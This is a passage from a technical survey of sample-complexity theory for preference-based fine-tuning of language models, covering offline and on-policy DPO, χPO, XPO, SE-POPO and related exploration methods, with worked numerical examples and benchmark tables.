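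*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that pessimism gives a 1/ε rate here too. For separate answers, the upper bound is of order ηSA(C*)²/ε. The lower bound is of order ηSA/ε and comes from a π0 that gives all answers equally often, so how the bound should depend on coverage remains open.

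The chi-squared divergence penalizes the ratio π/π0, averaged over the policy's own answers, whereas KL penalizes the average of the ratio's logarithm. An answer that the policy gives 1,000 times as often as π0 does counts as 1,000 in the chi-squared average but only 6.9 in the KL average.

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with a chi-squared penalty in the objective, an offline learner needs only about η · log N/ε ratings or comparisons, with no coverage factor and no pessimism. Under this penalty, a small error in an answer's estimated reward changes the answer's probability under the best policy in proportion to its probability under π0. The loss therefore depends on the mean squared error over π0's answers, which offline data keep small. Under a KL penalty, the change is instead proportional to the answer's current probability, which may be e^η times its probability under π0.

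The stronger penalty gives the learner an easier target by keeping the best policy close to π0, but coverage still matters when the goal is plain reward, as it is in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). Offline methods can suffer from overoptimization, where a model exploits errors in the learned reward and its true quality falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues ask whether this happens because the data contain too little information or because the methods use it badly, and they conclude that poor use is at least part of the cause.

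Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where the DPO loss has log(π/π0), χPO has

π/π0 + log(π/π0),

and it also clips the difference between the two answers' implied rewards to a fixed range. The change amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. This produces pessimism without an explicit uncertainty estimate, because the chi-squared divergence limits how much larger the average reward error can be on the policy's answers than on π0's.

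A simplified version of an example in their paper shows the difference. π0 gives each of two common answers about half the time, and their rewards are 0.5 and 0.4. It also gives a third answer once in 10,000 samples. The third answer's true reward is 0, but it doesn't appear in the labels, and the fitted reward function wrongly gives it 1.

DPO needs an η of about 22 to give the better common answer nine times as often as the other common answer. At that value, its policy gives the bad answer 91% of the time. χPO needs an η of about 38 for the same ratio, but its policy then gives the bad answer only 0.2% of the time. With a smaller η, DPO would give the bad answer less often, but it would also favour the better common answer less strongly. Huang and colleagues construct a harder problem where no value of η gives DPO a good compromise between the two.

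For any comparison policy π', χPO's expected reward is within ε of that of π' after about

C' · log|Π| / ε²

labels. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and C' is the average of π'/π0 over the answers that π' gives. The bound leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. χPO doesn't need to know in advance which answers the data cover well, but the guarantee is strongest against policies that mostly give those answers. Since C' is 1 for π0 itself, it also limits how much worse than π0 the trained model can be.

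The rate is slower because the goal is different. The chi-squared penalty lowers plain reward by about C'/η relative to π'. Keeping this loss below ε requires an η of about C'/ε. Substituting this into the coverage-free count of η · log N/ε gives C' · log N/ε², so the two results agree.

Choosing η this way requires knowing C', and Huang and colleagues have no method for estimating the best η from the data. If η depends only on the number of labels, the guarantee weakens to about (C')²/ε² labels. A simpler remedy in earlier papers adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, but its guarantee requires that any mixture of two policies in the class is also in the class. Neural networks don't generally meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues prove that the remedy can fail without it.

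χPO's guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. When preferences can form cycles, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can succeed in general with data that cover only the equilibrium policy. The learner also has to know how well that policy does against opponents that might exploit it, so the data must cover some of their answers too.

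## On-policy DPO: how each round improves the next round's data

The two-stage theorem doesn't cover DPO, because DPO's implied rewards have no built-in limit. In a 2026 ICML paper, Kim and colleagues give a proof for DPO itself, with a limit on how far the policy can move from π0. They track how coverage changes as the policy writing the answers changes, whereas most earlier analyses treat coverage as a fixed property of π0.

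### The algorithm

On-policy DPO starts from π0 and repeats three steps:

1. Draw n prompts, sample two answers to each from the current policy, and collect n labels.
2. Minimize the DPO loss on those n labels, with π0 as the reference policy.
3. Make the result the current policy.

After K rounds and K × n labels, the algorithm outputs the last policy. Like greedy sampling, it has no exploration bonus, but it draws both answers from the current policy and uses only the newest batch in each fit. Discarding the older labels is wasteful, though it keeps the proof simple because all the labels in a fit come from a single policy.

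### Linear policies and their coverage

The theorem concerns policies of the form

π_θ(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) · exp(θ · φ(x, a)),

where φ(x, a) is a vector of d known features with length at most 1, and θ is a vector of parameters with length at most R. Setting θ = 0 gives π0. By realizability, π* is in this class, with parameters θ*. The reward is then θ* · φ/η, up to a constant for each prompt, so the rewards of two answers differ by at most 2R/η. No policy in the class gives an answer more than e^(2R) times as often as π0. That rules out Song and colleagues' counterexample, in which DPO moves probability to an answer that π0 never gives.

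Comparing two answers gives information about θ only in directions where their features differ, so Kim and colleagues measure coverage by variance. The coverage of π* by a policy π is the smallest number C such that, in every direction, the variance of the features of π*'s answers is at most C times that of π's answers. C(r) is the worst (largest) coverage among policies whose parameters are within a distance r of θ*. It is 1 at r = 0 and at most e^(2r) in general.

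Suppose π0 gives answer A 1% of the time and answer B otherwise, A's reward is 0.92 higher than B's, and η = 5. Then π* gives each answer half the time. With a single feature that is 1 for A and 0 for B, θ* is 5 × 0.92 = 4.6. The feature's variance is 0.0099 under π0 and 0.25 under π*, so π0's coverage is about 25. A policy halfway there, with θ = 2.3, gives A 9% of the time and has a coverage of 3. Moving halfway to θ* therefore removes most of the coverage problem, an effect Kim and colleagues call coverage improvement.

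The theorem also requires that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the features of π*'s answers have a variance of at least λ in every direction, and that C(r) satisfy a mild growth condition, which the upper bound e^(2r) always meets. If the class can't represent π* exactly, the error has an extra term that more labels won't remove.

### From one round to the next

Suppose the current policy's parameters are within r_k of θ*. The proof first shows that, on pairs of answers from this policy, the new fit predicts the labeller's preferences with a mean squared error of about d/n. Converting this into an error in rewards costs a factor of up to e^(4R/η), because the sigmoid is nearly flat when two rewards are far apart. The result limits the variance of (θ̂ − θ*) · φ over the current policy's answers. Over π*'s answers the variance can be larger by a factor of at most C(r_k), and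 the diversity condition converts that variance into a distance. With high probability, the new parameters are within r_(k+1) of θ*, where

r_(k+1)² = A · C(r_k)/n, with A = 52 · e^(4R/η) · η² · (d/λ) · log(9Rn/(ηδ)).

This holds as long as r_(k+1) is at most η/2 and at most R. Only C(r_k) on the right-hand side changes from round to round.

In the example, C(r) = (e^r + 2 + e^(−r))/4. The table shows the recursion for two batch sizes, one ten times as large as the other.

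| Round | Error limit, A/n = 0.1 | Coverage | Error limit, A/n = 0.01 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.6 | 25 | 4.6 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.103 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0.100 | 1.00 |

Improvement is fast at first and then stops. Once coverage is close to 1, the error limit settles at about √(A/n), and only a larger batch can lower it. An offline learner's coverage stays at its starting value for every label, so by the same inequality it needs about 25 of the larger batches to reach an error of 0.10, while an online learner needs two or three.

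The batch also has to be large enough to start the process. With A/n = 1, the first round's error limit would be 5.0, which is larger than the starting distance, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

The main theorem turns this pattern into a formula. Choose a factor s between 0 and 1 by which the error should shrink each round. If η is comparable to R, the batch has to be of order A · C/R², where C is short for C(R). After K rounds, the distance from θ* is then at most

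max( (e/s) · √(A/n), s^K · R ).

The second term is the linear convergence in rounds that the paper advertises. The first is the floor.

### Comparing the label counts

In this section ε is the error in the parameters, not the shortfall in J. Reaching it takes a batch of order R²/ε² to lower the floor, or of order C to get started, whichever is larger, and about log(R/ε) rounds. Kim and colleagues give the total as

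max( R²/ε², C · log(R/ε) ),

assuming that η is comparable to R and leaving out d, λ and further logarithms.

They also prove that any learner restricted to labels on π0's answers needs at least order C/ε² of them. One of their hard cases resembles the offline ones of Ji and colleagues. It has a single prompt with one common answer and d rare ones, and half of the rare ones are slightly better than the other half. The target policies give all the answers about equally often, but nearly all the offline pairs contain only the common answer.

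For C = 1,000 and R = 5, the formulas give:

| Parameter error ε | Offline, at least C/ε² | On-policy DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,900 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 250,000 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 25 million | 40 |

The ratio levels off at C/R². Kim and colleagues describe the result as an "exponential separation in overhead", where overhead means only the factor that multiplies C, which is 1/ε² offline and log(R/ε) online. The total number of labels still grows as 1/ε² in both cases. With online sampling, as in the two-stage method, coverage adds to the number of labels instead of multiplying it.

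The offline bound is probably too low. Its proof sets the reward equal to θ · φ, but by the paper's definitions it should be θ · φ/η. Restoring the 1/η brings the rewards closer together and makes each label less informative, which multiplies the bound by η², or about R². The offline counts in the table then become 2.5 million, 250 million and 25 billion, and the ratio levels off at C.

The 1/ε² rate is equivalent to the near-linear rate, but it measures error as distance between parameters instead of shortfall in J. The paper proves that the KL divergence between two of these policies is at most the squared distance between their parameters, so a parameter error of 0.1 means a divergence of at most 0.01. At η = 5, the shortfall in J is then at most 0.002. If ε instead denotes the shortfall, and η is comparable to R, the term R²/ε² becomes η/ε. The corrected offline bound becomes ηC/ε, which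 has the same form as the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues for offline learning.

Few developers would care about a shortfall below 0.002, so the first row of the table is the realistic one. In that row, most of the online labels go into overcoming poor coverage. When good answers are rare, any method that starts from π0 needs a first batch of roughly that many labels.

### How large each batch should be

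Equal batches are inefficient. The R²/ε² term has a factor of log(R/ε), which the formula does not show separately from its other logarithms. At ε = 0.001, the algorithm as written would run nine rounds of 25 million labels each, or 225 million in total.

The number of labels needed to shrink the error from r by a given factor is proportional to C(r)/r². This is large when r is large, because coverage is poor, and when r is small, because the target is precise. If π0 gives answer A only once in 22,000 samples, the example starts at a distance of 10 with a coverage of 5,500. Reducing the distance from 10 to 5 takes 55 relative units of labels. Halving it takes 1.5 units from 5, 0.6 from 2.5, and 0.9 from 1.25, but 100 from 0.1.

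Kim and colleagues therefore suggest a large first batch, then smaller ones, and a large final batch. If coverage grows faster than r², batches that shrink geometrically for about log R rounds reduce r to a constant, and one final batch of order R²/ε² completes the reduction. The total is then a constant multiple of the first batch, plus the final batch, and the number of rounds no longer depends on ε. However, a developer can't use the theorem to set the batch sizes, because they depend on C(r), which nobody knows for a real model.

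### Two rounds with designed answers

A second algorithm does not depend on coverage. It runs on-policy DPO for two rounds, but takes only half of its samples from the current policy. The other half come from a fixed distribution over prompts and answers, chosen before training to make the labels as informative as possible.

The choice is based on a classical result in experimental design. A G-optimal design distributes measurements among a set of options in the way that minimizes the largest prediction variance over all of them. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that for any set of options described by d features, this minimum is d, in suitable units.

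Preference labels complicate this because they show only differences between answers to the same prompt. Kim and colleagues first find the best distribution of answers for each prompt, measuring features relative to their average for that prompt. They then compute a second design over all prompt–answer combinations and use it only to decide how often to use each prompt. The largest variance under the combined design is at most d². They leave open whether this can be reduced to order d.

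In the first round, the designed samples limit the reward error on every possible answer, however rarely π0 gives it. The resulting policy then covers π* to within a constant factor, and the second round's samples from that policy bring the error down to the target. If η is comparable to R, each round needs about

d · R²/ε² labels,

with no factor for C or λ. Here ε is the typical error in θ̂ · φ on π*'s answers.

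The guarantee requires ε to be at most about 1/d, so the smallest batch it covers is about d³R² labels. For R = 5, this is 25,000 labels with 10 features and 25 billion with 1,000 features.

The offline lower bound doesn't apply to the designed samples, since they don't come from π0. The second round is still worth having because, if all the labels came from the design, the same inequalities would give d³R²/ε² labels, d² times as many as in each of the two rounds. With d = 10, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is 250 million labels instead of 2.5 million per round.

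The method is much simpler than that of Xiong and colleagues, which must compute a new exploration policy after each of its many rounds. But it requires solving an optimization problem over all possible answers to every prompt, which is infeasible for text without approximation. The design might also include answers so odd that people could not judge them reliably. Kim and colleagues evaluate the method only theoretically.

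### Factors left out of the count

The counts so far leave out most of A. If a vector of d features has length at most 1, the features' variances can't all exceed 1/d, so λ is at most 1/d and the factor d/λ is at least d². The offline lower bound, with error measured as ordinary distance, includes only a factor of d, so the theorems prove a saving of at most about C/d instead of C. In the hard cases C grows exponentially with R and can easily exceed d, but with several thousand features and C = 1,000, the theorems don't prove that online data saves anything.

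λ can also be far below 1/d. If π* gives one of two answers 99.9% of the time, the variance of the feature in the earlier example is only 0.001. A large η therefore hurts twice, because it puts π* further from π0 and leaves less variety in π*'s own answers.

The label count also includes a factor of e^(4R/η). If B = 2R/η is the largest difference in reward between two answers, this factor is e^(2B), the square of the e^B in the two-stage bound. It is 7.4 when B = 1 but about 22,000 when B = 5. Kim and colleagues omit it from the headline count by assuming that R/η is bounded, which they consider reasonable because developers usually set the KL coefficient 1/η between 0.01 and 0.1. Without that assumption, they still find an advantage for online data in the hard case, but only when η is above 4 and ε is well below e^(−2R/η).

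The two-answer example shows roughly how loose the bound is. Its values of λ = 0.25 and d = 1 are the most favourable possible. Even so, A/n = 0.1 requires about 49 million labels per batch for three rounds and a 5% chance of failure. A direct calculation of the standard error suggests that about 2,500 labels on π0's answers would give a typical error of 1.6, the limit after the first round. Only about 50 of those pairs would compare A with B. The theorem explains why coverage improves, but its numbers are not useful for planning a labelling budget.

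### Learning from reward differences

A developer who already has a reward model loses information by reducing its scores to a win or a loss. Reward distillation trains the policy on the difference in score between two answers. A related method, preference distillation, replaces the random label with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to each outcome.

Without random labels, learning is faster. Suppose the fitted policy matches the reward model's score differences exactly on n sampled pairs. A policy that was wrong on much more than p/n of all pairs, where p measures the complexity of the policy class, would almost certainly have failed on at least one of the n. The error per round is therefore of order 1/n, whereas it is of order 1/√n for DPO. Kim and colleagues prove that after K rounds the average absolute error is at most of order

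max( R · p/n, R · s^K, ε_RM ),

where s is again the shrink factor, ε_RM is the reward model's own error, and logarithms are left out. A target of ε takes about 1/ε pairs per round instead of 1/ε².

This rate is in terms of queries to the reward model, not human labels. Human labels affect the result only through ε_RM. The fast rate also requires a policy class that can reproduce the reward model's scores exactly. Otherwise, it slows to 1/√n.

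Kim and colleagues criticize one existing distillation method, REBEL, for keeping each new policy close to the previous one rather than to π0. If each round is solved perfectly, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π0 · exp(Kη · r), as if η had been multiplied by K. In the running example at η = 1, the better answer's probability reaches the target of 40% after one round, but rises to 97% after five and 99.98% after ten. Kim and colleagues propose either measuring drift from π0 throughout or subtracting the reward that the current policy already implies before fitting the next one.

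For a developer who wants the highest reward, the same drift is an advantage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that a fixed reference can be harmful when training aims for maximum reward. They construct a problem where the base model gives a best answer at least one time in six on average. Plain policy-gradient training still drives the probability of that answer to almost zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovering to within ε of the maximum reward takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow that reward is too weak to help.

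They solve this by resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round. If each round's fit is accurate enough, the loss in reward after T rounds is at most log(2C₀)/(ηT), where C₀ is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best answer. With C₀ = 6 and η = 1, the bound is about 0.025 after a hundred rounds. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for an on-policy version of REBEL. The two papers are compatible because one aims at π* and the other at maximum reward. However, the collapse does show that a model's coverage can get worse during training. Kim and colleagues rule this out by assuming large batches and an exact solution in each round, rather than a limited number of gradient steps.

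### Language-model experiments

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. They started from Pythia 1.4B, used a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels, set η to 10, and ran each method five times. On-policy DPO clearly improved over five rounds, both in reward and in win rate against the starting model as judged by GPT-5 mini. Offline DPO levelled off after one pass through its data and then declined.

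However, the on-policy model received five times as many labels as the offline model. It got new labels in all five rounds, while the offline model made five passes over the answers from the first round. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many offline labels would have achieved the same result.

The second test used Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and a reward model called ArmoRM. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%. The offline figures are for three passes through the data, or five for REBEL.

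| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation, reference π0 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with the implied reward subtracted | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

On-policy DPO gained 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points in its three rounds. The theory predicts these shrinking gains, but almost any training method has them. On-policy DPO was behind offline DPO after one round but finished about four points ahead. REBEL declined after its third round, as Kim and colleagues expected, but by less than a point, and the corrected version finished only 0.3 points above REBEL's best score. Both differences could be noise. Distillation did not beat DPO on this measure despite its faster rate, but it finished slightly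 ahead without the adjustment for length, at 44.1% against 43.5%.

Repeated rounds may also help for reasons other than better coverage. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* compares offline and iterative DPO on Pythia models when both start from the same labels. Iterative DPO still performs better, although its separate preference model adds no new evidence about the true preferences. This is partly because the preference model judges generated answers more accurately than DPO's implied reward does. An offline method that trains on the preference model's predicted probabilities performs about as well as iterative DPO and takes about 42% less time.

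On-policy answers can also be a poor choice for the first round. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either their own answers or UltraFeedback's stock answers, and used the same preference model to label both. Llama 3 did better with its own answers, going from 24.6% to 34.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in one round, against 27.7% with the stock answers. Zephyr 7B went from 8.1% to 13.7% with its own answers but to 20.8% with the stock ones. After that first round on stock answers, a second round on its own answers took Zephyr to 33.3%, against 23.8% with more stock answers. For the small model Phi-2, a first round on its own answers lowered the score from 5.8% to 4.2%.

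Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse answers first and high-quality ones later, which fits the theory of Kim and colleagues reasonably well. Below the threshold C, training on a batch of the model's own answers is not guaranteed to improve the model, and a varied set from another source can replace the designed samples. But nobody has measured C for these models, so the threshold is only one possible explanation of Zephyr's reversal.

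## Exploration bonuses: rare good answers and lopsided preferences

In Kim and colleagues' theory, on-policy DPO improves its own coverage once its first batch of labels is large enough. If π0 almost never gives a good answer, that batch may have to be enormous, because labels on other answers may provide no information about the good one. Even after good answers appear, if they beat π0's answers almost every time, more comparisons with π0's answers reveal little about which good answer is best.

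### An answer that never comes up

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that sampling from the current model can fail with only one prompt and two answers. Answer A has reward 1 and answer B has reward 1/2. π0 gives A with probability p = e^(−η/8), and the learner considers only two policies, π0 and π*. It runs online DPO, drawing a pair of answers from the current policy each round and refitting to all the labels so far.

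As long as both answers are B, each label compares B with itself. Both candidates predict a 50% chance of either outcome, so the DPO loss can't separate them and the learner may keep π0. Under π0, the chance that A appears in a given round is at most 2p. With probability at least one quarter, the learner therefore sees nothing but B for the first

1/(2p) = ½ · e^(η/8) rounds.

During this time it loses at least 1/8 in J, because always answering A would raise the expected reward by at least 1/4 and add a KL penalty of only log(1/p)/η = 1/8.

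The formula gives fewer than two rounds at η = 10, so the theorem rules out almost nothing there. The formula gives about 260 rounds at η = 50 and 134,000 at η = 100.

The argument also applies to greedy sampling, which draws one answer from π0 and the other from its current policy, because that policy is also π0 until A appears. Wu and colleagues left open whether the exponential factors in their bounds are necessary, and this partly settles the question. Their guarantee holds whichever of several equally good fits the learner picks, and any such guarantee has to grow at least as fast as e^(η/8), which is still far below their e^(2η).

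The example's weakness is that it relies on a tie, and a learner with two candidates that fit equally well could try the one it hasn't tested. A second version, which works for any π0, has the same weakness. It has K possible answers, with K at most e^(η/8), and gives a reward of 1 to the answer π0 gives least often and 0 to the rest. Online DPO can then fail for K/2 rounds. In both versions the learner needs a reason to try the untested candidate, and an exploration bonus provides one.

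### XPO: one more term in the DPO loss

The method that Xie and colleagues propose, XPO (for "exploratory preference optimization"), repeats two steps:

1. Draw a prompt, sample one answer from the current policy and the other from π0, and collect a label.
2. Choose the policy that minimizes the DPO loss on all the labels so far plus α · Σ log π(a′|x), where the sum runs over the answers a′ that came from π0.

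The extra term is low for a policy that rarely gives π0's answers. Because probabilities add up to one, such a policy must put its probability on other answers.

This is a form of optimism, as the Gibbs formula shows. Any policy π implies rewards that satisfy

V(x) − r(x, a′) = −(1/η) · log(π(a′|x)/π0(a′|x)),

where V(x) = (1/η) · log Z(x) is the highest value of J that anyone could reach on the prompt if those rewards were right. A policy that makes a′ less likely therefore implies a larger gap between the best achievable value and the reward of a′. Among candidates that fit the labels about equally well, XPO picks the one whose implied rewards leave the most room for improvement on π0.

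In the two-answer problem, the first label almost certainly compares B with B. Both candidates fit it, but π* gives B less often, so XPO switches to π* in the second round and starts comparing A with B. If A had been a bad answer, it would have lost most of these comparisons, which would have raised the DPO loss of π* and made XPO switch back to π0.

KL-UCB needs a separate bonus for every answer, whereas XPO needs only one extra term that a developer can compute from answers already in the dataset. Its guarantee is that the best policy it produces comes within ε of the optimal J after about

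B² · e^(4B) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

labels, where B is the range of the reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The rate in ε is 1/ε², so XPO doesn't exploit the KL penalty as the near-linear methods do. Xie and colleagues believe that a faster rate is possible under a strong penalty but don't prove it.

C_cov, the coverability, is the smallest number C for which some distribution over answers covers every candidate policy to within a factor of C. This distribution can differ from π0, and the learner doesn't have to know it. For one prompt, C_cov equals the sum, over all answers, of the highest probability any candidate gives that answer. With two candidates it is at most 2, even though C* in the example is about 268,000 at η = 100. If any of K answers might be the only good one, the class needs K candidates that each favour a different answer, and C_cov is about K. A bonus can't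 help there, since no learner can do much better than trying the answers one by one. A more general version of the theorem replaces C_cov with a quantity related to the eluder dimension, which is of order d for rewards built from d features.

The bound has no factor that grows exponentially with η, so a developer can raise η as ε shrinks and approach the highest plain reward. The exponential greedy bounds don't allow this. With large batches of suitable size, XPO also needs only about 1/ε policy updates for roughly the same total number of labels.

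The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains π*, and a bound on every candidate's log-ratio to π0. It also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the new loss. That is a strong assumption, because the extra term makes the loss non-convex even for the linear policies of the previous section, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to get harder as η grows.

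Some similar-looking bonuses have no effect. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine a design from two other papers that fits a reward model to the labels while also favouring reward models with a high best value of J. Adding the same constant to every reward raises that value without changing the fit or the Gibbs policy, so the bonus can be met without any exploration. Li and colleagues prove that the set of resulting policies is the same with or without it. XPO's term avoids this problem because it depends on the policy's probabilities, not on the constant. Li and colleagues propose a bonus that depends explicitly on π0 and pushes harder towards answers that π0 rarely gives.

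### Many samples, few labels

Even with a perfect bonus, the learner still has to generate the rare answer. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count labels separately from the answers the learner generates, most of which may never receive a label. They study the same linear policies and assume that the learner discovers an answer's features only by sampling it.

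Their lower bound concerns generated answers. When rewards range from 0 to 1 and there are at least η³ features, a learner that doesn't label a substantial share of all possible answers must generate on the order of

min(C*, e^(η/2))

of them. The hard case hides one good answer. A policy in the class is unlikely to produce it unless its parameters already point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search through directions, of which there are exponentially many, or it can draw about C* answers from π0 until the good one turns up. Poor coverage therefore always costs computation, but it need not cost labels.

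Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, makes use of this difference:

1. For each of many prompts, draw a large number of answer pairs from π0. Collect labels on a pair only if its features differ in a direction that the labelled pairs so far leave uncertain.
2. Fit a reward to all the labels.
3. Draw one answer from π0 and another from an approximate Gibbs policy of the fitted reward, treating any reward difference in a still-uncertain direction as zero. Collect labels on both.
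4. Repeat the second and third steps, and output a random mixture of the policies used.

The number of labels in the first step stays bounded however many pairs the learner draws, because each labelled pair reduces the uncertainty in its direction. The learner can set uncertain differences to zero, rather than treat them optimistically, because the search has already covered the directions that π* uses. Setting them to zero also keeps the policy close enough to π0 for rejection sampling to work, which takes about C* draws per answer.

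For ε below 1/η, the method needs about η · B² · d²/ε labels, a near-linear rate with no coverage factor. The bound has no exponential in B because the labels are numerical ratings. Foster and colleagues say the method extends readily to comparisons.

The algorithm requires a lot of computation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of generated answers is C* · η² · B² times the square of the number of labels. With d = 10, η = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, it needs 100,000 labels and C* times a trillion generated answers. The theorem shows that the computation grows polynomially, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is practical.

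Another theorem covers methods like XPO, which change the training loss and then sample from the resulting policy. If a standard conjecture about the hardness of logic problems is true, no method that collects labels only on answers from policies in the class can be efficient in both labels and computing time, even if the time is allowed to grow exponentially with η. XPO needs few labels for linear policies, so its optimization must be intractable in the worst case. Gradient descent might still do well on the problems developers face in practice.

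For text, C* multiplies over tokens. If π* is twice as likely as π0 to choose each of 100 tokens, C* for the whole answer is about 10³⁰. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that explores partial answers. The amount of computation it needs depends on the ratio for single tokens, which is only 2 here. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to have a simple linear form at every token, which a simple reward for the whole answer doesn't guarantee.

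### When one side always wins

A rare answer can be hard to learn from even after it turns up. The labeller prefers the higher-reward answer with probability σ(z), where z is the reward gap, and this curve flattens as z grows. The table shows the curve's slope, σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), and the number of comparisons needed to measure z with a typical error of 0.1.

| Reward gap | Better answer wins | Slope | Comparisons needed |
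|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

Suppose one answer's reward is 5 higher than that of π0's answers, and another's is 5.5 higher. They win 99.3% and 99.6% of their comparisons with π0's answers, and telling those two rates apart takes thousands of labels. If the two answers were compared with each other, the better one would win 62% of the time, which is detectable after about a hundred labels.

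For a large gap z, the slope is close to e^(−z), which is why the theorems contain an exponential in the reward range B. Nearly unanimous labels are also less noisy, so the counts in the table grow only as e^B, the same factor as in the two-stage bound. Kim and colleagues get e^(2B) because they divide the error in the win rate by the smallest possible slope and then square the result. XPO's label count contains a factor of e^(4B), which is 485 million at B = 5.

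Xie and colleagues call the exponential an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and point out that all earlier guarantees have it. But the table suggests a way to avoid it, because the number of labels needed depends on the gap between the two answers in a pair, and the learner chooses the pairs.

### SE-POPO: a stronger opponent each time

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this freedom to replace the exponential dependence on R_max with a polynomial one. They attribute the exponential dependence to drawing the second answer from π0. As the model improves, its answers beat π0's nearly every time, so the labels no longer help it improve.

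SE-POPO runs in about B stages. Each stage has a fixed comparison policy, which is π0 in the first stage. In every round, the learner compares an answer from its current policy with one from the comparison policy, then minimizes the DPO loss with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the comparison policy. At the end of the stage, a random mixture of the policies the learner used during that stage becomes the next comparison policy.

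Suppose the best answer's reward is 10 higher than that of π0's answers, so it wins 99.995% of the time. A stage that gets within 10 percentage points of this win rate produces a policy that wins about 90% of the time. If that policy's answers are all equally good, their reward is log 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than π0's, which leaves a gap of 7.8 to the best answer. Further stages of the same accuracy reduce the gap to 5.6, 3.5, 1.6 and 0.6. No stage requires distinguishing a win rate of 99.9% from one of 99.99%. Once the comparison policy is within about 1 of the best answer, the slope of the win rate is close to its maximum, and an error in the win rate causes a reward error of similar size.

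The exploration bonus also matters. XPO's bonus favours candidates that imply a very high reward somewhere. SE-POPO's bonus depends on the predicted win rate, which can't exceed 100%, so raising the implied reward of a response that already wins adds almost nothing.

The theorem states that SE-POPO comes within ε of the best plain reward after about

d · B⁷ · log N / ε²

labels, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. It requires η to grow faster than the square root of the number of rounds in a stage. The rate is again 1/ε², as one would expect for plain reward. At B = 10, B⁷ is 10 million, while XPO's e^(4B) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The seventh power is itself large, however, and it falls below the two-stage method's e^B only when B is above about 21. For more moderate preferences, a developer with good coverage and a fixed KL penalty would still have the better guarantee from the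 two-stage method.

The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features of a pair of answers. This doesn't match the Bradley–Terry model well, because there the probabilities are a logistic function of the difference in rewards. Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general classes, replacing d with a complexity measure.

They tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. Computing the full bonus requires new samples during training, which was too slow, so they kept only the part that lowers the probability of the comparison policy's answers. A reward model supplied the labels in three rounds, and the table gives the results after the third.

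| Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts, training judge | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO is ahead on every measure, but by only about one point when the judge is the reward model used in training. Chen and colleagues regard tests with that judge as the realistic ones and say that public benchmarks with a different judge offer little insight. The evidence for bonuses is weak by their standard, because the larger gain is on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two. Both bonuses made answers about 4% longer than DPO's.

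A separate test without any bonus supports the diagnosis better. After the third round, iterative DPO reached a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model when both answers in each pair came from the current model, and 89.4% when one came from π0. The two versions were level at about 87% after the second round. The printed average rewards for the third round favour the version that uses π0, but the two figures appear to be swapped. Including an answer from π0 in every pair protects against losing π0's abilities, as greedy sampling shows, but that answer becomes a weak comparison as training goes on.

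### Exploring only what the old data lack

Developers usually start with some comparisons. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds such an existing dataset to XPO. In each round, its method, HPO, draws γ pairs from the offline dataset, combines them with all the online pairs so far, and minimizes XPO's loss on the combined set. Song and colleagues' HyPO has the same full name, but it adds unlabelled samples to offline training rather than offline labels to online exploration.

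If the offline pairs already determine the reward in some directions, optimism has nothing to explore there. For rewards built from d features, the paper's bound on new labels is of order

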